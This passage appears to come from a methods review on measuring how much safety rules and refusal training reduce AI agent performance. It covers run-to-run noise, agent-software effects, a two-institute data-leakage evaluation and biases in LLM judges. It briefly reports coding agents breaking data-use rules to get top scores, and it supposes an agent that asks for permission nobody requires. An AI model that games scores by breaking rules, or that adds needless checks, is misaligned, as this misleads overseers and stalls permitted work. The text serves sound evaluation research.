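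David and Gervais also found no refusals or held-back actions by either version of Gemma 4 31B in the records of individual trials. In one task, the official version opened the right file and wrote a plausible report but named the wrong function, while the altered version named the right one. Telling the official version that the work was authorised and defensive did not help, and it completed none of the 150 trials. Three other wordings of the authorisation did no better on a smaller set of tasks.

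A score of 0% on simple coding tasks is suspicious in itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page lists scores for the official 31B model of 80.0% on competitive programming problems and 86.4% on simulated shop-service tasks that require tools, both obtained in a mode that lets the model reason at length before it answers. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested the same model with that mode off, and it still handled 90–94% of 156 simulated banking cases correctly in each of five agent programs. The model can evidently follow instructions and use tools. Of the eight models in David and Gervais's study, only the two altered Gemma versions completed more than one of the 60 everyday coding trials, so the agent software or the scoring probably caused much of the difficulty.

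Ordinary coding tasks are a useful control, but they differ from the security tasks in difficulty and subject as well as in how likely they are to provoke a refusal. The harmless tasks in *V³AST-Bench* come closer to isolating the cause because each is matched to a risky task. David and Gervais could have written similar matched tasks by replacing each security flaw with an ordinary bug. Potham's grid world needed a control for the same reason, since the red-tile rule also made the route longer.

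### Too few successes to show a loss

The measured performance loss from refusal training is the altered version's success rate minus the official version's, so it can never exceed the altered version's rate. The altered Qwen model completed 2% of its trials, so the measured loss could have been at most 2 percentage points. The altered Llama model never succeeded, so that comparison could not have shown a loss.

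The same limit applies to part of the Gemma comparison. Neither version of either Gemma model triggered a flaw or verified a fix, and these two task types make up 60 of the 150 trials. Leaving them out raises the 31B gap from 13 points to 22. Triggering a flaw is also the type that most resembles an attack, so one would most expect refusals there. The altered version had no successes in 30 trials of this type, so the Wilson interval for its success rate extends to 11%, and the comparison could have missed a loss of that size.

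The official Gemma models had near-zero success rates, and they nearly always failed for reasons other than refusing, such as naming the wrong function. Trials that fail this way can't show whether a refusal would have prevented success. The study therefore doesn't show that refusal training is harmless for these models. To test this, researchers would first have to get the official versions working on the ordinary tasks and then repeat the security tasks.

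Rates near 100% cause a similar problem when researchers are looking for an improvement. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory systems for coding agents, includes two groups of tasks that an agent without any memory completed in all 18 trials. No memory system could have improved on that, so the study does not count those groups as evidence. Similarly, to measure how much a safety measure lowers performance, researchers can first run the agent without it and drop the tasks the agent never completes. They then need new trials for the comparison. If they reuse the trials that selected the tasks, lucky successes will inflate the success rate without the safety measure and make the loss look larger than it is.

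### When the agent software favours one model

David and Gervais used the same agent software for both models in each pair, but the same software can suit one model better than another. Their first version of the software accepted tool requests in only one exact format. On a subset of ten tasks, the official Gemma 4 31B failed to use the tools in all 50 trials, while the altered model failed in one. They then wrote a less strict version that lists the available files at the start, opens a relevant file if the model repeatedly requests the list, and corrects two common formatting mistakes. They used this version for all the main results.

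| Agent software | Official: successes | Official: tool failures | Altered: successes | Altered: tool failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Forgiving | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The measured gap between the two models doubled from 10 to 20 points, although neither the models nor the tasks had changed. That shift is large compared with the 13-point gap in the main experiment, but it is uncertain. The interval for the altered version's improvement is −4 to 24 points if its two sets of trials are treated as separate samples, and the five extra successes could all have come from a single task. The fall in the official version's tool failures from 50 to none is much more certain, and it means that the version's score of zero with the strict software was not evidence about refusals.

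Other experiments have found effects of this size or larger. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three agent programs on general research tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate differed by up to 28 points between programs when trials affected by a software defect were excluded, and the gap was 14 points when those trials were counted as failures. One of the programs also had a different set of tools, which may explain part of the difference. In Huyut's banking experiment, the choice of program changed one model's rate of correctly handled cases by 11.5 points, which took it from first to last among four models. Gemma 4 31B's rate changed by only 3.8 points.

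*Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports the largest difference. A small Gemma 4 model scored 0.82 out of 1 in their own agent program and 0.27 in the best of three alternatives. They had an interest in this result, but their account of the failures is informative. In the three alternatives, 31 of this model's 54 trials scored zero, and 53 of the 54 ended within two minutes, although the model had at least 90 minutes. A zero in such an experiment often means that the agent gave up early, which is weak evidence about what the model can do.

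Agent software doesn't always affect scores this much. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that two of its three set-ups changed average safety scores by less than 2 points. But one set-up raised Llama 4's score by 3.8 points, and another lowered Gemini's by 2.3. A small average effect can therefore hide larger effects on a comparison between two particular models.

### Later comparisons with altered models

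*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared the official Gemma 4 31B with a different altered version, prompting both about vulnerable code without an agent program. The official version was better at several diagnostic tasks, especially when the prompt used neutral language. The altered version was better at writing repairs: 32.8% of its patches for Java programs compiled, compared with 9.0% of the official version's. Outright refusals were not the main reason for lost performance. These results are evidence against interpreting the official model's 0.7% in David and Gervais's experiment as a general inability to do security work.

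Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, tested newer models from DeepSeek and GLM on two sets of security tasks. They ran each task once per model, so they didn't count repeats as independent evidence, but the variation between runs is unknown. Three of their four main comparisons showed no clear difference. In the fourth, the altered GLM model completed 36 of 120 tasks and the official one completed 22, a difference of 11.7 percentage points with an interval of 3 to 20.

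To correct for making four main comparisons, they multiplied the smallest p-value by four, which raised it from 0.009 to 0.037. The altered model had 20 successes that the other model didn't match, and if one of them had been a tie, the corrected value would have been 0.059. They found no refusals that could explain the gain, but the excerpts they checked contained text from only about a fifth of the messages.

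Zabihi and Pelaseyed, who run a security company, also obtained results for the same 120 tasks from an outside provider that used different agent software. In those results, the official GLM model completed 69 tasks and the altered one 56, so the altered model was 10.8 points worse instead of 11.7 points better. The agent software might explain the reversal and the choice of tasks can't, but the provider also hosted the models and scored the results differently, and nobody has verified that its models were the same versions.

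## Ten repeats of the same software tasks with no rule changed

Zabihi and Pelaseyed ran each task once per model, so we don't know how much their success rates would have changed in a second run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation by running coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, changing nothing between runs. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. On 20 similar tasks, the noise would be about five times as large, which is enough to hide a substantial drop in performance from following safety rules, or to make one appear where there is none.

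### Sixty thousand trials

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software. The agent receives the code and the report and must fix the problem, and automated tests check the fix. Bjarnason and colleagues used three models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two agent programs, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two temperature settings. Each of the twelve resulting set-ups attempted the 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 trials.

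| Model and agent program | Temperature | Mean success rate | Standard deviation (points) | Worst and best pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4% and 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8% and 25.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8% and 32.4% |

Across all twelve set-ups, the standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The standard deviation measures this variation better than the gap between the best and worst passes, because that gap grows with the number of passes. Ten draws from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations.

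If researchers ran these 500 tasks once with a rule and once without it, the difference between the two success rates would have a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points. Even if the rule did nothing, they would differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. In half of those cases, the rule would appear to have made the agent worse.

### Why temperature zero doesn't make results repeatable

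A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). At temperature T, the probability of a token with score s is proportional to e^(s/T). If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first is chosen 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.3% of the time at 0.2. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

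In practice, a model set to temperature zero often gives different answers to the same request. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

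The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects the order of its additions. The server's load can therefore change the last digits of the model's token scores, and when two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks.

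Software can force the same order regardless of batch size. This made all 1,000 answers identical, but in a separate speed test it raised the time for a job from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later version. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes batch effects as a threat to evaluations that assume repeatable output. Researchers can no longer set the temperature to zero on some models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default, and on earlier models zero "never guaranteed identical outputs".

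In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard deviation at a temperature of zero was higher in four of the six combinations of model and agent program and unchanged in the other two. These rises may be noise. With ten passes per setting, one standard deviation has to be about twice the other for the difference to be significant, and the largest rise, from 0.7 to 1.2 points, was smaller than that.

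Setting the temperature to zero lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate on nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4% but barely changed Devstral-2's (63.5% and 63.8%). Researchers who choose zero for repeatability may therefore be measuring a noticeably worse agent than the one people use.

Given these results, some of the variation between Sah and colleagues' passes may have come from the agents as well as the simulated customers, even at temperature zero. Potham's grid tasks are much shorter than software tasks, so ten trials at temperature zero might vary less there.

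Luck would still affect a test of a safety rule even if the agent were perfectly repeatable. Adding the rule changes the prompt, and any change to the prompt can alter which of two almost equally likely tokens the agent picks, and therefore what it does next. The measured loss in performance would be the same every time, but part of it could come from the rule's wording rather than what it forbids. Researchers could average out this effect by testing several wordings of the same rule.

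### How one token can change the outcome

Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated trials token by token, starting after the shared prompt. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, trials typically first differed at the 5th token when the temperature was 1.0 and at the 56th when it was zero. For all three models on nano-agent, trials usually diverged within the first few percent of their length.

A different word that may not matter in a chatbot's reply can matter in an agent's, because the agent's text turns into actions and the model then reads their results. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a support agent that receives the same message three times. It might ask a question in one trial, look up the account in the next and pass the customer to a human in the third.

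One pair of trials shows how this can happen in coding. Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, handles lists that run over several pages. Both trials ran at temperature zero, and their outputs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then the agent in one trial planned to search for the relevant class, while the agent in the other planned to check the Django source code. The first agent searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

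A single pair of runs can't establish that the wording at token 94 caused the failure, because the first agent could still have put the code in the right place after it. Researchers could test this explanation by restarting the agent many times from each of the two versions and comparing the success rates.

### Success once in five attempts and five times in five

Many tasks come out the same way however the text varies. Two statistics show how often they don't. Pass@k is the chance that an agent completes a task at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it completes the task in all k. If the agent made m attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates are

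pass@k = average over tasks of [ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) ]

pass^k = average over tasks of [ C(c, k) / C(m, k) ]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose an agent solved a task in 7 of 10 attempts. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 21 of them contain only successes, so the task adds 21/252, or 8%, to the average for pass^5. Any five attempts include at least one success, because there were only three failures, so it adds 100% to the average for pass@5.

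With R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview had a success rate of 34.4% on one attempt. Its pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, was 52.9%, and its pass^5, the share solved all five times, was 15.5%. In five attempts, it would therefore never solve about 47% of the tasks and get mixed results on another 37%. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. If it solved each task either always or never, all three figures would be 34.4%.

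Devstral-2 on nano-agent was more consistent. It solved 63.5% of tasks on a single attempt (pass@1), 76.2% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 49.1% in all five. The largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 in the paper is 24.9 points. Its introduction describes this figure as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but DeepSWE-preview's gap is 37.4 points.

A safety rule could reduce consistency without changing the average completion rate. For example, an agent might always complete 10 of 20 tasks and never complete the other 10. After its developer adds a rule, it might complete each task in the first group 80% of the time, because it sometimes stops to ask for permission it doesn't need, and each task in the second group 20% of the time, because the rule makes it read the instructions more carefully.

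| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 50% | 84% |
| Five successes in five (pass^5) | 50% | 16% |

The rule doesn't lower the average success rate, but the agent would be much less useful to anyone who relied on it for the same ten jobs every week. The rule would also make its effect harder to measure, because every pass gives exactly 50% without it, while with it the success rate on the 20 tasks has a standard deviation of 9 points between passes.

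The pass^k calculation can be just as informative for rule adherence. An agent that obeys a rule in 99% of independent trials has only a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a violation.

### From 500 tasks to 20 or six

If an agent completes a task with probability p, the variance of one attempt is p(1 − p). When the results of different tasks are independent of each other, the noise of a full pass is

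standard deviation of one pass = √( average of p(1 − p) / number of tasks )

The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, as Wang (2025) derives in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. With 20 tasks instead of 500, it is √25, or five, times as large. The median standard deviation therefore rises from 1.5 points on 500 tasks to 7.5 points on 20 tasks and about 14 points on six.

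These figures grow by another factor of √2 for the difference between one pass with a rule and one without it, to about 11 points on 20 tasks and 19 on six. With 20 tasks, we would see a gap of more than 21 points in either direction about one time in twenty even if the rule had no effect. With six tasks, the bell curve is only a rough approximation because the success rate can only move in steps of 17 points.

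The scaling assumes that tasks vary independently within a pass. A server fault or a silent model update could break this assumption by affecting many tasks at once, but the published results suggest that independence is a good approximation here. A task with success probability p gives mixed results in five attempts with probability 5q(1 − q), where q = p(1 − p). Since q can't exceed 0.25, the share of mixed tasks limits the range of the average q. For DeepSWE-preview, 37.4% of tasks were mixed, which implies a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 points for one pass of 500 tasks. The observed value was 1.5. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the formula gives 1.1 to 1.2 points, and the observed value was 1.1.

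Another assumption is that the small set has the same mix of difficulties as the large one. Tasks that the agent always or never completes add no noise, while tasks it completes half the time add the most. If the agent completed every task half the time, the standard deviation would be 11 points with 20 tasks and 20 points with six.

Two other studies show how much this mix can vary. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems five times each, mostly at a temperature of 0.3, and on average about 80% of the problems came out the same way every time. These were single answers and not agent tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding agent went through 32 test scenarios five times. It always passed 15 of them, always failed one, and had mixed results on 16. The same calculation gives the noise to expect from each mix:

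| Model and tasks | Mixed results in five attempts | Standard deviation on 20 such tasks (points) | On six such tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models, programming problems | 20% | 4.6–5.2 | 8–9 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 27% | 5.4–6.0 | 10–11 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 37% | 6.4–7.1 | 12–13 |
| GLM-5.1, coding scenarios | 50% | 7.5–8.2 | 14–15 |

The figures of 7.5 and 14 points are therefore reasonable for agent tasks of middling difficulty and somewhat high for more clear-cut ones.

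Estimates scaled from 500 tasks apply only to pass/fail scores. In *EvoWeb* (2026), coding agents built and updated 32 web applications and received an overall grade on a 100-point scale. The standard deviation of that grade over three passes ranged from 0.4 points for Claude Fable 5 to about 2.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, while scaling from 500 tasks would have predicted 6. Partial credit probably explains some of the difference, since an agent that fails one check can still earn most of the grade. The published figures are also about a fifth too small because their formula divides by three, the number of passes, instead of the usual two.

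Noise can also be much larger. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to improve an existing agent and rescored the unmodified original each time. Over four or five measurements, the original's score had a standard deviation of 4.5 points on the steadiest of five benchmarks and 20.8 on the least steady. So few measurements give only rough estimates, but researchers clearly should not apply one benchmark's noise figure to another.

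Researchers can estimate their own noise from a few runs if they keep the result of every task. For each task, they calculate (c/m)(1 − c/m) × m/(m − 1), where c is the number of successes in m runs, then average the results across tasks and put that average into the formula above. This is much more precise than taking the standard deviation of the run totals. In Wang's simulation of 100 tasks and five runs, where every attempt had a 50% chance of success, variance estimates from the totals were about 500 times as variable as estimates from the individual tasks. Both methods measure only the noise from repeating the same tasks, and a different choice of tasks would add more.

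### Advice on repeats, and the missing safety rule

Bjarnason and colleagues advise researchers to estimate success rates from several full passes, calculate in advance how many they need, and report pass@k and pass^k alongside the average. For these 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they recommend about 9 passes per agent to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect 1 point. The score on a set of 20 similar tasks would have 25 times the variance, so detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 225 passes per agent.

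None of the 60,000 trials tested a safety rule, and Bjarnason and colleagues did not record whether agents broke one. Their results can't show whether a rule lowers success or changes how consistent an agent is. With a small change to the design, they could run ten passes with a rule and ten without, which by their calculation would be enough to detect a drop in success of about 2 points.

Recording violations matters because they can raise the score. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, under rules about which data the program could learn from. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Scores varied more between identical runs than average scores varied between the six combinations, and comparisons based on three runs ranked the weaker combination higher 28–44% of the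 time.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the data rules, and these included the seven highest scores. A comparison based only on scores would have rewarded the violations. They would also have been easy to miss in a small experiment, because at a rate of 10 in 312, ten independent trials would contain no violation 72% of the time.

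## Two government institutes testing agents on the same twelve tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues changed nothing between runs, so their success rates varied only by chance. When two teams build their own versions of a test, differences between the versions add to that variation. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea each used their own testing software to give the same twelve tasks to the same three models, and they mostly got similar results. But on half of the tasks, one model fully completed 58% of its trials in Singapore and 35% in Korea. Error bars calculated from one institute's trials can't account for such differences, or for systematic mistakes by the language model that grades the trials.

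### One set of tasks, two sets of software

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work, with no attacker involved. Each institute wrote six tasks. In one of Singapore's tasks, the agent schedules a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes mention a possible lawsuit against that company, and the agent may share this information only with colleagues. Other tasks include processing a refund, booking a flight and writing public help pages from internal records.

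Each institute ran 360 trials, with each model attempting every task ten times. Each task has between 5 and 15 yes/no criteria. A trial is fully correct if it meets all the criteria about the work itself, and fully safe if it meets all the applicable criteria about data. A data criterion doesn't apply if the agent never reached the relevant step, so an agent that sends no email isn't scored on whether it kept secrets out of the email.

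At both institutes, a separate model graded the trials and played the user. The rest of the set-up differed. Singapore wrote its own testing software, while Korea used a framework called Inspect. Korea connected its agents to some live services, such as a real Slack workspace, while Singapore used imitations. Singapore's simulated user took part in the conversation directly, but in Korea the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. Singapore stopped a trial after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages.

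### Similar safety results and one large gap

Baek and colleagues published counts but no confidence intervals. Newcombe's method gives these for the differences in fully correct trials:

| Tasks and model | Fully correct, Singapore | Fully correct, Korea | Difference (points) | 95% interval | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's tasks, Model A | 38.3% | 41.7% | −3.3 | −20 to 14 | 51.7% | 56.7% |
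| Singapore's tasks, Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 23.3 | 5 to 39 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Singapore's tasks, Model C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 6.7 | −11 to 24 | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| Korea's tasks, Model A | 71.4% | 70.0% | 1.4 | −15 to 18 | 46.4% | 40.0% |
| Korea's tasks, Model B | 74.5% | 66.7% | 7.9 | −9 to 24 | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| Korea's tasks, Model C | 65.4% | 50.0% | 15.4 | −3 to 32 | 36.5% | 38.0% |

The institutes agreed well on safety. Their fully safe rates differed by no more than 8 points, and Model B was the safest on both sets of tasks at both institutes. The institutes disagreed about which model did the work best. On Singapore's tasks, Model B had the most fully correct trials of the three models in Singapore's tests and the fewest in Korea's.

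Something about the two set-ups probably affected Model B, which was fully correct in 35 of 60 trials at one institute and 21 of 60 at the other. It was fully correct in all ten trials of one onboarding task at both institutes, so the whole gap comes from the other five tasks. On those, the counts are 25 of 50 and 11 of 50. Fisher's test gives p = 0.006 for that difference, or 0.04 after multiplying by six for the six comparisons. Chance is a more plausible explanation if the onboarding task is included, which raises the p-value to 0.017, or 0.10 after the same correction.

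The scoring rule also made the gap look larger. Model B met 91% of the individual correctness criteria on these tasks in Singapore and 86% in Korea. Each task has about five criteria, and a trial that misses any of them is not fully correct. If the criteria were independent, those shares would produce fully correct rates of about 61% and 44%, turning a 6-point difference into an 18-point one.

### Looking for the causes

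Part of the 15-point gap for Model C comes from how the institutes counted unfinished trials. Singapore stopped 17 trials of Korea's tasks at its step limit, 8 of them by Model C, and Baek and colleagues left them out of the rates. Korea stopped none, but 15 of its trials on the same tasks met no correctness criterion, 9 of them by Model C. The two sets of trials may have failed in the same way, but only Korea's were included in the rates, as zeros. If Singapore's unfinished trials count as failures, Model C's rate there falls to 57% and the gap shrinks to 7 points.

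The simulated users were another source of variation. In one flight-booking trial, the agent said it couldn't find the reservation, and the user invented a confirmation number, flight times and a price. In another, the user said it would book the flight itself. In about 5% of Singapore's trials, mostly with Model B, the user began to act as the assistant. Baek and colleagues say that these conversations generally recovered within a few turns and did not seem to lower the scores.

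They don't trace the gap for Model B to any one of these differences, but conclude more generally that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software. The institutes could narrow down the cause by exchanging parts of their set-ups. If each regraded the other's saved trials, any change in the scores would come from the grading. If Singapore then ran its agents with Korea's way of asking the user, that would show the effect of that difference too.

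An earlier round produced a much larger gap between the two institutes. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), the best model was both fully correct and fully safe in 43 of 109 trials in Singapore (39%) and 9 of 110 in Korea (8%). The interval for this 31-point difference is 20 to 41 points. The Singapore institute attributes the gap to differences in the set-up and the agent software. Both institutes still ranked the three models in the same order.

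### Why one team's error bar leaves this out

In that earlier round, Singapore's trials alone give an interval of 31–49% for the best model, and Korea's give 4–15%. Each interval describes what would happen if the same institute repeated its test with the same software. Each institute used the same software in all its trials, so its trials can't show how much changing the software would affect the results.

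Suppose that results from different teams vary with a standard deviation of s because of their set-ups. If one team runs n independent trials and finds a success rate of r, the standard error of that rate, as an estimate of the average over all such teams, is

√( s² + r(1 − r)/n )

With s = 10 points and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 12 points for 60 trials and 10 points for 6,000. The extra trials help little because they reduce only the sampling error, not s. Two teams are enough to show that s is not zero, but not to measure it well. The 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from two values runs from about half to 32 times the estimate.

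A flaw in a test set-up changes the measured performance loss from a safety rule only if it affects success differently with and without the rule. Set-ups can affect one side of a comparison more than the other, as happened when David and Gervais changed their agent software. On Singapore's tasks, Model B's fully correct rate was 20 points above Model A's when tested in Singapore but 7 points below it when tested in Korea. This 27-point shift is uncertain by about 25 points either way. A safety rule that makes the agent ask the user more questions might similarly appear to reduce performance more in Korea's set-up, where each question requires a tool call.

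The problem also occurs outside agent evaluations. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes supposedly identical evaluations whose scores differ by up to 20 percentage points, and gives an example in which different testing software caused the gap.

### Lessons on repeats from a larger exercise

Both institutes had also taken part in a 2025 exercise by an international network of government institutes, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. In the exercise's cybersecurity part, two models attempted 119 tasks ten times each under the standard settings. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The confidence intervals were still wide after ten attempts, especially when the researchers divided the results by temperature, tools or prompt.

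Reading individual trials revealed that one task's instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually called "encrypt.py". This error directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Running more attempts would only have given a more precise estimate of the error's effect.

In the part of the exercise on fraud and data leaks, each model attempted each of 156 tasks once in each language. A difference of 2 percentage points is about three tasks, so Seah and colleagues gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact rates.

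### How often judges and people disagree

Annotators checked a tenth of the trials in the Singapore–Korea evaluation. They agreed with the automated judge on 405 of 408 criteria in Singapore (99.3%) and 390 of 408 in Korea (95.6%). Agreement on whole trials is lower because one disputed criterion can change a trial's result. In Singapore, it was 91.7%, or 33 of 36 trials. Baek and colleagues give no such figure for Korea, but if the 18 disagreements there were spread at random, about 40% of the trials would contain at least one.

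Most of the disagreements were about interpretation. In one trial, the agent had to summarise a list of software issues without revealing sensitive data, but it read only their titles. The judge rated its handling of the data as safe because it never opened the issues. The annotator said the criterion didn't apply because the trial hadn't tested the agent's ability to remove sensitive data.

In the earlier round, the judge and the annotators disagreed on 18% of safety verdicts at both institutes. The judge often treated access to sensitive data as a violation, even if the agent disclosed nothing. In the 2025 exercise, one judge disagreed with people in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Both were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter than people.

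People are also an imperfect standard. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students watched recordings of phone agents and judged whether each had succeeded. Pairs of students agreed only 88.4% of the time on average.

A high agreement rate can also mean little if one answer is much more common than the other. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two automated judges agreed 80% of the time on whether faulty reasoning had caused a failure. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.17. It is calculated as

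kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.17 implies that the judges would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance, so their observed agreement of 80% was little better than chance.

The direction of a judge's errors matters more for a success rate than their number. The main judge in *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, disagreed with people on 148 criteria, but it was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69, so the errors largely cancelled out. Another judge, which scored each screenshot separately and kept the best score, gave an average of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from people.

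### How a judge can create a loss

If a judge makes the same kinds of mistakes in both conditions, it can't create a cost of compliance where none exists. It can do so if it makes different mistakes when the rule is present. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true success rate t and the rate that the judge reports. If the judge recognises a share a of real successes and wrongly accepts a share b of failures, then

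reported rate = t × a + (1 − t) × b

Suppose an agent truly completes 60% of its tasks with or without a rule about private data. Without the rule, the judge recognises 95% of the successes and wrongly accepts 10% of the failures. With the rule, the agent leaves private details out of its summaries, and the judge mistakes some of these summaries for incomplete work. It now recognises only 80% of the successes:

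without the rule: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 61%

with the rule: 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 52%

The rule appears to lower success by 9 points, although the true loss is zero. With 60 trials per condition, the 95% interval for the loss runs from about −9 to 27 points, so a careful reader would draw no conclusion. With 6,000 trials per condition, it runs from 7 to 11 points, and almost everyone would wrongly conclude that the rule lowers success.

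Researchers can correct the error by having people grade a sample of trials, estimating a and b from it, and solving the equation for t:

t = (reported rate − b) / (a − b)

This gives 0.51/0.85 = 60% without the rule and 0.42/0.70 = 60% with it. But the sample has to include trials from both conditions. If researchers checked the judge only on trials without the rule and used those error rates for both conditions, they would get 0.42/0.85 = 49% with the rule, and the false loss would grow from 9 points to 11.

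The correction also takes a lot of human grading. If people graded 100 real successes and 100 real failures in each condition, the corrected loss would still be uncertain by about 9 points either way, even with unlimited automated grading. Comparing 200 human-graded trials per condition, with no automated judge, would leave an uncertainty of about 10 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an error of this kind in a comparison of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's verdicts showed it 12.7 points behind, with an interval of 8 to 17. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33 points.

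Grading errors may also have differed between models in the Singapore–Korea evaluation. In Korea's sample, the judge and the annotators disagreed on 11 of 136 criteria for Model B and 2 of 136 for Model A. This evidence is weak because it comes from about a dozen trials per model.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers some of these problems. It advises evaluators to check judges against people on a representative sample, run several trials per item and report uncertainty. It formally excludes agent evaluations but notes that many of the practices apply to them. For a test of a safety rule, a representative sample would need enough trials from each condition to compare the judge's error rates between conditions.

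### No condition without the rule

The Singapore–Korea evaluation can't measure how much complying with the data-handling requirements lowers performance, because neither institute ran the tasks without those requirements. The correctness and safety scores come from the same trials, and the share of trials that were both fully correct and fully safe is only a safe success rate, like the one Sah and colleagues reported.

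In one of Singapore's tasks, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. Models A and C were fully correct in every trial but never fully safe, while Model B was fully safe in every trial and fully correct in 8 of 10. The 20-point gap in correctness is between different models, so it does not show that obeying the rule lowered success. Model B might have failed twice even without the rule.

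Adding the missing condition, in which agents work without the safety rules, would take another 360 trials per institute and some changes to the correctness criteria. In one of Korea's tasks, the agent passes customer details to two partner companies. To be marked correct, it must read the guideline on what it may share and mask the customer's phone number. An agent without the guideline would probably fail both criteria, which would make the rule appear to improve performance. The institutes would have to restrict the correctness criteria to work that the agent should do in either condition. Each could then calculate how much the rules reduce performance, and the difference between their results would give a first indication of how much the estimate depends on who runs the test.

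## Repeated trials, tasks and models as separate sources of uncertainty

An experiment can measure only the kinds of variation it includes. The Singapore institute's trials could not show what would change with Korea's software. Similarly, sixty attempts at one task can't show how an agent would do on another, and six models can't show how a seventh would react to a rule. Claims about repeated attempts, other tasks and other models each need their own error bar, and for the same data one bar can be several times as wide as another.

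### What the studies repeated

| Experiment | Trials per task, model and condition | Tasks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potham, detour layout | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Sah and colleagues, airline tasks | 3 | 50 | 2 |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, AgentDojo | 1 | 97 | 5 |
| David and Gervais, security tasks | 5 | 30 | 4 pairs |
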